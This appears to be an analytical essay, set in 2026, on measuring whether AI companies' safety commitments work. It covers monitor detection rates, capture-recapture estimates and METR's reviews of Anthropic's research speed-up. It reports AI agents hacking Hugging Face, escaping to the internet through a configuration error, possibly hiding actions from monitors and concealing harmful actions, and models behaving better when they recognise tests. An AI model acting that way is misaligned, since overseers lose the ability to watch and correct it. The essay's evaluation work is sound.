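Most of the difficulties also apply to AI companies, which decide for themselves whether to sign, write many of their own targets, and can usually withdraw without a penalty. The chemical studies suggest that an evaluator should measure several outcomes, since a promise may improve the one that newspapers report and not the others.

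Studies of Responsible Care had data that AI lacks. Every chemical plant above a certain size had to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, and the reports began before the promise. The plants estimated their own emissions, and GAO complained that companies changed their methods of estimating waste from year to year. Even so, AI has no comparable mandatory register that reaches back before 2023. It also has only a handful of leading developers, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants.

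Even with a register, AI incidents would lack a consistent unit of measurement. A pound of a given chemical was as toxic in 1995 as in 1988, but a chatbot giving a dangerous answer in 2023 is hardly equivalent to an agent breaking into another company's computers in 2026. Pollution also happens every day, whereas AI commitments aim partly at catastrophes that have never happened. If none occurred before or after the promise, comparing the two periods can't show whether the promise helped.

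### The pauses and the pacing pledge of 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for doing a task well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other workloads that did not yet meet its new security standards. OpenAI said it acted because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and because its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

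OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause around September 20. But NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) dates the incident itself to September 2. If both dates are right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to stop training. The "2" may be a mistake for "20", in which case it stopped almost at once. A checker should take the date from the incident log.

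Outsiders confirmed much less than OpenAI announced. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. These findings concern the safeguards, and the public has only OpenAI's word that training stopped and for how long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), for example, restates the company's account of the August pause.

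Anthropic's pledge was about the pace of AI development. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The sentence, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), gives no target speed or date. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Outsiders can check whether an evaluator has started work, but it is much harder to check whether the pledge slowed development.

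In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate can't show whether Anthropic broke its pledge. METR used data that Anthropic provided between mid-August and late October 2026, so the comparison reaches back to about October 2025, eleven months before the pledge. Suppose that Anthropic's speed was 1 in October 2025 and 2 in late October 2026. It would have doubled over the year whether it fell by 9% after the pledge, from 2.2 in early September, or rose by 11%, from 1.8.

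A proper test would need monthly estimates from before and after September 12, over a period long enough for the pledge to affect the work. Even a clear slowdown would not prove that the pledge caused it, because a chip shortage could also slow the work.

### Looking inside one company

With so few companies to compare, a researcher may learn more from differences within one of them. A company could introduce a safeguard on some training runs before others and compare the number of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had an opportunity to do this in August, when it began moving workloads into more secure environments in stages. But it kept many of the waiting workloads paused, which was surely the right choice for safety but meant they had no incidents to count. Even without the pauses, the comparison would only show whether the safeguard worked, not whether OpenAI introduced it because of a promise.

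Process tracing examines whether a promise influenced a decision. The researcher reconstructs the decision step by step and looks for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. OpenAI's August statement provides enough detail to do a little of this. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company restricted work that involved running code or using the internet, which a sensible company might have done without a framework. The framework seems to have mattered more on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended required monitoring from training and evaluations to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, so the statement doesn't show whether the framework alone would have led to a pause.

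Now suppose that a company postpones a launch from March to May and says that a safety commitment was the reason. An investigator would want to see the following documents, with dates that nobody could have changed afterwards:

| Document | Sign that the commitment caused the delay | Sign of a commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the launch calendar | The March date stands until the model fails a test | The date slips before the test result arrives |
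| Test report and the framework then in force | The result crosses the framework's threshold | The result is below the threshold |
| Minutes of the launch decision | Someone cites the commitment to a colleague who wants to launch | The discussion is about rivals, prices or server capacity |
| Records of staff time and computing | Engineers fix the model and retest it | Engineers move to another product |
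| Release approval | The launch follows a successful retest | The launch follows the arrival of new servers, with no retest |

Some of these documents would prove much more than others. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding it if the commitment caused the delay ÷ chance of finding it otherwise)

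A press release that credits the commitment for the delay is weak evidence, because the company would probably publish one whether or not the commitment caused it. If the chance of such a release is 95% when the commitment caused the delay and 80% when it didn't, seeing one moves even odds to only about 1.2 to 1. Minutes that show the head of sales losing an argument over the threshold are much stronger evidence. If the corresponding chances of finding them are 30% and 3%, finding them moves even odds to 10 to 1. An investigator who finds no such minutes should not conclude much, because on these figures they would usually be missing even if the commitment had caused the delay.

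OpenAI's new alert procedure could produce unusually good evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false must pause the run immediately. The logs should show when each alert arrived and when staff paused the run. If staff used to let valuable runs continue for hours after similar alerts and now pause them at 30 minutes, the rule is probably the reason.

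A commitment can also work without anyone mentioning it. Staff who know that a model has to pass a test may never propose a launch date that leaves too little time for it, so there is no argument or delay to record. An investigator could still look for this effect in the company's calendars. If the commitment made a difference, the company should have started planning longer testing periods soon after adopting it, and only for the models it covers.

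## Building indicators from data the developer supplies

To compare outcomes before and after a promise, a researcher needs a measure of the outcome, and most possible measures of AI harm come from developers' own records. Those records contain test scores, alerts and blocked actions, but they rarely show harm itself. The researcher therefore relies on indicators, which are quantities observed in place of an outcome that nobody can observe directly.

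An indicator is valid to the extent that it improves when the outcome improves, worsens when the outcome worsens, and doesn't change for other reasons. The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, one way to measure how much AI helps programmers is to time their tasks, but METR (2026) notes that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task a poorer guide to how much they get done.

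### Choosing what to count

Anthropic's figures on its own AI agents show how much an indicator's design matters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. Over the month, it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

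The designer of an indicator should first write down the outcome it is meant to represent. Here that might be damage done by agents that exceed their authority. Blocked actions do no damage, so counting them measures this outcome only indirectly, and the actions the monitor let through matter most.

Anthropic was right to publish both the number of blocks and the number of decisions, because a bare count of blocks would tend to rise whenever the company ran more agents. But the rate per decision can halve without anyone being safer if a new model splits the same work into twice as many small decisions. A rate per completed task would be less affected by such a change. The total count also matters, because a harmful action does the same damage however many harmless ones accompany it.

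Somebody then has to define an unauthorised action. A developer that does this alone will be tempted to choose a definition that few of its agents' actions meet, so an outsider should at least approve the wording and test it on old cases to see whether two people classify them the same way. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers lack a standard method for this kind of reporting and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

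The developer and the outsider should agree on an indicator's definition before the data come in. A later change, even an improvement, can make the old and new figures impossible to compare. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for instance, defined its risk thresholds in more detail than before, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer that changes a definition should recalculate the old figures, or publish figures under both definitions for a while.

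The threshold is the value at which somebody has to act, and it needs a justification, such as the number of incidents that staff can properly investigate in a week. The developer should also publish an error range with each figure.

Finally, the designer should say in advance which result would suggest that safety got worse. Otherwise, if the monitor blocks more actions next year, Anthropic could say the monitor has improved, and if it blocks fewer, Anthropic could say its agents behave better. Either explanation might be true, but the indicator can't reveal a decline in safety if every result can be interpreted as an improvement.

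### What the monitor misses

Like the number of flaws that red-teamers find, a count of incidents depends partly on how well someone looked. These invented figures show how far the real and reported numbers can pull apart:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions that happened | 200 | 120 |
| Share that the monitor detected | 20% | 60% |
| Unauthorised actions that the company reported | 40 | 72 |

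Incidents fell by 40% because the company's agents behaved better, but the published count rose by 80% because the company also bought a better monitor, which caught more of them. If the two years were reversed, the company would report a large improvement even though its monitor had deteriorated and its agents were behaving worse.

False alarms add another complication, because some of the actions that a monitor blocks are harmless. The number of real incidents is:

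real incidents = alerts × share of alerts that are genuine ÷ detection rate

A reader can't work out how many unauthorised actions Anthropic's agents attempted in August just from knowing that the monitor blocked one decision in 47,000. If 10% of the 21,000 blocks were genuine and the monitor caught half of all unauthorised actions, the agents attempted about 4,200. If it caught only 5%, they attempted about 42,000. The 10% and both detection rates are invented for illustration.

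An evaluator can estimate the detection rate by planting test incidents. The evaluator inserts harmless imitations of unauthorised actions into the agents' activity, keeps the list secret from the people who run the monitor, and counts how many the monitor catches. If it catches 30 out of 50 in year 2, the estimated detection rate is 60%. Dividing the 72 reported incidents, not counting the planted ones, by 0.6 gives an estimate of 120 actual incidents.

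But 50 is a small sample. The 95% range for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 74%, so the real number of incidents could be anywhere from 98 to 155. For year 1, when the monitor would catch about 10 out of 50, the range is 129 to roughly 450. Because the two ranges overlap, the evaluator could not be confident that incidents had fallen. With 500 planted incidents in each year, the ranges shrink to 170–242 for year 1 and 112–129 for year 2, which makes the fall clear. So the evaluator should work out before starting how many incidents to plant.

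The planted incidents also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are too obvious, the evaluator will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the number of incidents. This is difficult to avoid, because people can only imitate the kinds of incident they have thought of.

### Counting with two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed incidents without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals when they cannot catch them all. It requires two detectors that look for the same incidents separately.

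Suppose that detector A finds 60 incidents, detector B finds 50, and 30 incidents appear on both lists. Of the 50 that B found, A also found 30, or 60%. If A catches 60% of all incidents, the 60 it found are 60% of 100:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 different incidents (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 went undetected. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 115.

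The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that A is just as likely to catch an incident that B missed as one that B caught. This assumption fails when both have the same blind spot. Imagine that both detectors read the same activity log, and that agents carried out another 100 unauthorised actions that the log never recorded. A still finds 60, B still finds 50, and 30 still appear on both lists. The estimate is still 100, although the true number is now 200, and the evaluator could not tell from the figures that the estimate was wrong. Such blind spots exist in practice. One of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

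A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. If each detector catches 90% of 50 obvious incidents and 10% of 150 subtle ones, A and B will each find about 60, with about 42 in common. The estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 42, or about 86, when the true total is 200. An evaluator who suspects that both detectors miss the same things should treat the estimate as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic has a second monitor that reviews the agents' transcripts after the event and flags about 100,000 of them a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human, according to Mint. If this monitor were detector B and the monitor that blocks actions were detector A, the two lists would hardly overlap if blocking an action removed the evidence that B looks for. With only 10 incidents in common instead of 30, the estimate in the first example would rise from 100 to 300. To avoid this, B would have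 to review every attempt, with A's response left out of the record. Even then, two monitors built on similar language models may well miss the same incidents, so it would be better to compare one of them with a different kind of source, such as staff reports or complaints from the owners of affected systems.

### Disasters too rare to count

Neither method helps with catastrophes that have never occurred. The number of catastrophes is a lagging indicator, which changes only after the harm is done.

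A developer's accurate report of three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of three years without one would be 97%. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance would still be 73%. Three such years therefore move even odds between these two possibilities to only 1.33 to 1 in favor of the lower risk. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout. The risk from AI does not stay constant, because the systems of 2023 were much less capable than those of 2026.

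A zero may also mean that a detector was not working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that sorts content, here to catch dangerous uses). It then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could not have learned anything about misuse from a lack of alerts from that classifier during the gap.

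A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs. Examples include the number of near misses and the time staff take to fix severe flaws. Nobody can check these indicators against catastrophes that have not happened. An evaluator can check whether months with more near misses also have more minor incidents, but small accidents may have different causes from large ones. So the developer mostly has to argue for each step between the indicator and the harm, and outsiders have to judge the argument.

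Tests of dangerous capabilities are the most common leading indicators in safety frameworks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that would require costly safeguards. He suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For weapons of mass destruction, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly rely on cheaper tests. A model that fails the cheaper tests would very probably fail the limit eval too, but one that passes them might still fail it.

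Developers can also set an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Such a threshold is useful only while the test can still distinguish between models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

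### When the model recognises the test

A test score stands in for how a model behaves in real use, and it stops doing so if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. The score is a mixture of the two:

tested rate = (share recognised × 0.5%) + (share not recognised × 5%)

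If the model recognises 20% of the tests as tests, it misbehaves in 4.1% of them. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80%, the figure falls to 1.4%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had dropped by two thirds, although customers would notice no difference.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the review, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken Anthropic's assessment of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

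A developer should therefore publish, next to the score, its estimate of how often the model recognised the test. It can count the cases where the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this count is a minimum because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Records of real use avoid much of this problem, so figures like Anthropic's on blocked actions are useful if they come with a detection rate. The problem still partly affects planted incidents, because a monitor that is itself a language model may flag them for seeming artificial.

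### Anthropic's twofold threshold

In 2026 the most closely watched indicator built from developer-supplied data was the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up research. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes its definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The worry is that if AI speeds up the building of better AI, people will have less time to check each new model.

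By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, takes this to mean security that could stop the best-resourced hackers in the world, which RAND considers impossible for now. So Anthropic, which measured the speed-up, also had something to lose if the speed-up was 2.

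In the public version of its August 14 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version to review the section on automated research, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what that version contained. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

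The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold, which its own staff did not believe.

The threshold is meant to get safeguards in place early, so reaching it would not by itself have meant that a catastrophe was likely. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low in the same report, though ai.rud.is found that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim in the February edition that the risk was very low. In a November comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave her own view that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

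### How much the estimate can move

The findings that Cotra mentions came from METR's separate study of Anthropic's internal data. Its main public evidence is a composite score that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The result depends heavily on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

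| Choice | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Data in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Treating one model's gains as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the first two figures. The 1.4 comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of its evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't see.

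METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main estimate. Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The threshold's wording also leaves unclear whether the whole increase in speed counts or only AI's contribution. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the increase. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old speed, counting only AI's contribution gives a speed-up of 1.8, which is below the threshold, while counting the whole increase puts the company at the threshold. The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff presumably already had some help from AI, so the speed-up over a period without AI could be larger. But METR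 also thinks that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during that period, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's study on November 5, the day METR published it. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a much weaker one for publishing "not yet by a factor of 2" in August when the private estimate was almost 2, since competitors could learn little from a number close to 2 about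 how to achieve it.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after McCandlish's promise, in an amendment filed on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

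In a system card dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing rests on a forecast of Anthropic's research as a whole. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, adds that the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic anticipates as well as one it observes. On that reading, the central question in August was what Anthropic expected from its next models, which "not yet" didn't answer.

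The filing did not say which safeguards would follow. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

### Publishing the estimate instead of a verdict

Other developers also publish bare verdicts. FutureSearch quotes Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon as listing "CCL not reached" for its thresholds on automating and accelerating AI research (a CCL is a critical capability level). A reader can't tell from this whether the model is far below the level or just short of it, or how confident Google is.

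A more useful statement would give the estimate, its interval and what the interval leaves out. With METR's figures it could read:

> AI capabilities at the company are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of models or tasks. Other reasonable assumptions about the tasks give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

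A reader can infer from this statement that there is a roughly 40% chance of a speed-up above 2, even though the central estimate is below 2. The statement also does not reveal how the company achieved the speed-up.

The developer still has to decide whether to act, and it should fix the rule beforehand in terms of probability. If p is the chance that it has crossed the threshold, acting is worthwhile when:

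p > cost of acting too early ÷ (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)

If acting too late would be nine times as bad as acting too early, the developer should act once p exceeds 10%. Under that rule, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to act in August, because it privately considered it plausible that the speed-up was above 2.

A rule like this would trigger expensive safeguards whenever the data were poor, but that also gives the developer a reason to collect better data. The greater danger is that a developer could avoid the safeguards by claiming more certainty than it has, so someone outside the company should approve the method for calculating the interval before the results arrive.

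## Combining what people report with what is measured

By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum on most of its tests of whether AI could do research on its own, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees what its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do. Their answers are a perception measure, which is based on what people say they believe or experience, while an outcome measure is based on recorded events or test results, such as the number of incidents in a year.

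Employees know things that logs don't record. A log can show that a safety test ended on Tuesday, but not that a manager wanted it finished by then whatever it found, or that the tester kept a doubt to herself because a colleague who spoke up last year lost his project. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic study that combined records of how engineers used its coding tool with a survey of 132 of them and 53 interviews. Many worried that they were losing deeper skills, such as writing and critiquing code. An engineer who is losing the ability to critique code is also getting worse at reviewing code that an AI wrote. Usage records alone would have missed this concern and shown only that people were delegating more work to the tool, which looks like progress.

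People are much less reliable about quantities than about events. An engineer probably remembers whether somebody told her to skip a test last month, but she may have little idea how much faster AI makes her work, because she would have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

### Sixteen employees and a claim of very low risk

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument was that the model could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that AI research would give an early warning for other fields. In May, METR published a review of this argument, for which Anthropic had shared the survey questions and some details of how it followed up on the answers.

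The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if every employee chose it, the result couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR rated this a significant fault and suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

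Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, and one of the five had still not directly answered the question. METR said Anthropic's summary had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. It left this complaint out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

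Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. This kind of follow-up can lower the number of alarming answers but not raise it, because nobody checks whether the people who gave reassuring answers also misread the question. METR thought that employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

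The wording may have influenced respondents too. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor faults. But the number matters, because even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had firmly said no, as many as one in six of its researchers could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

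METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. This matters because Anthropic could run the same survey on a much more capable model before anyone outside had tried it, and the lowest available answer would again be "<50%".

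### Developers who thought they were faster

METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work, because people had misjudged it in an experiment METR ran in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took.

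According to the paper's abstract, which Language Log reproduces in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected beforehand that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown itself is uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates only a 67% probability that AI slowed the programmers down, under a weak prior (one that assumes little about the answer). Even if AI made no difference, programmers who thought it had saved them 20% of their time were wrong by 20 percentage points.

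These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the programmers were using models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, and this time the measurement was the weaker evidence. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some participants withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the measured speed-up was probably too small.

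METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants told it so. It calls its own data only very weak evidence of how much more. The participants' accounts also helped METR see that its measurement was off, although in 2025 a measurement had corrected what people believed.

### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers about how AI affected their work. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person produced with AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the median for value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

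One of METR's examples shows how far apart speed and value can be. Suppose that an academic spends 10% of her week using AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long, and AI doesn't help with the rest:

speed gain = (90% × 1) + (10% × 30) = 3.9

Someone at a university who used AI to build a website can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built it without AI, and her university may hardly care that it exists, so the value of her work has barely changed. A company that asks only about speed will probably overestimate what AI adds to its research.

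METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment, though METR concedes they may have overreacted to it.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other participants came from its staff's professional networks. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Having 349 respondents instead of 16 reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if most of them misjudge their productivity in the same direction.

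METR still recommends surveys, since they are cheap and AI companies can easily run them internally. It would prefer that companies survey managers or people who study productivity, rather than individual engineers. The survey also collected accounts of AI systems that took harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. METR hasn't analysed these accounts yet, but a survey may be the best source for this kind of information, since a successfully hidden action would be missing from the logs.

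### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Perception and measurement differed even more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to informal polls on the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

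The estimated speed-up was only a factor of 1.9 on the main outcome measure, a composite benchmark score that is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other assumptions gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

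METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Suppose that a project used to take ten days, five of them spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and does nothing for the waiting, the project now takes 5.4 days:

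company speed-up = 10 ÷ (5 ÷ 12 + 5) ≈ 1.8

An engineer on this project could correctly say that she codes 12 times as fast even though the company progresses only 1.8 times as fast. A poll result of 12 and a benchmark result of 1.9 therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. This doesn't show that Anthropic's employees were right, because the split between coding and waiting is invented. METR concluded that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress but "challenging to interpret", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

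The fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview had already prompted a similar argument. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what the number meant. On one straightforward reading, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could, without AI, do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely and, in the copy on LessWrong, guessed with low confidence that the multiplier was about 1.55. Anthropic's employees may have had something much narrower in mind when they answered.

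Recorded figures can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. But he had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase is unnecessary code. The benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may also exaggerate real improvement.

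METR gave the benchmarks more weight than the polls, which seems right, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from seeing exactly how METR weighed the two. In a separate report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

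### Why averaging the two can mislead

A company with a staff survey and a set of test results may be tempted to combine them into one safety score. Suppose that its perception score rises from 60 to 80 in a year, while its outcome score falls from 50 to 40:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60 | 80 |
| Outcome | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 55 | 60 |

The company can announce, without falsifying anything, that its safety score improved by five points even though its measured results got worse by a fifth. When the two are averaged, a large rise in confidence outweighs a smaller fall in results.

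Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If perception has weight w and outcome has the rest, then:

change in score = 20w − 10(1 − w) = 30w − 10

The score rises if the weight w is more than a third and falls if it is less, so whoever picks the weight decides whether the company's safety appears to have improved. There is no correct weight, because survey points and test points have no common unit.

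The rise in the perception score might not mean that anyone became more confident. Suppose the score is the percentage of staff who believe they could stop an unsafe release. Last year 60 of 100 employees believed this. Then 25 of the 40 doubters resigned and the company did not replace them. This year 60 of 75 employees believe it, so the score has risen from 60% to 80% without anyone changing their mind.

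It is better to publish the two figures side by side, each with last year's value and an explanation of how the company produced it. When they move in opposite directions, somebody should find out why. The cause might be harmless or serious:

| Staff answers | Recorded results | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | A new monitor catches incidents that the old one missed | Detection rates in both years |
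| Better | Worse | Worried employees have left | Exit interviews, and the answers of people who took part both times |
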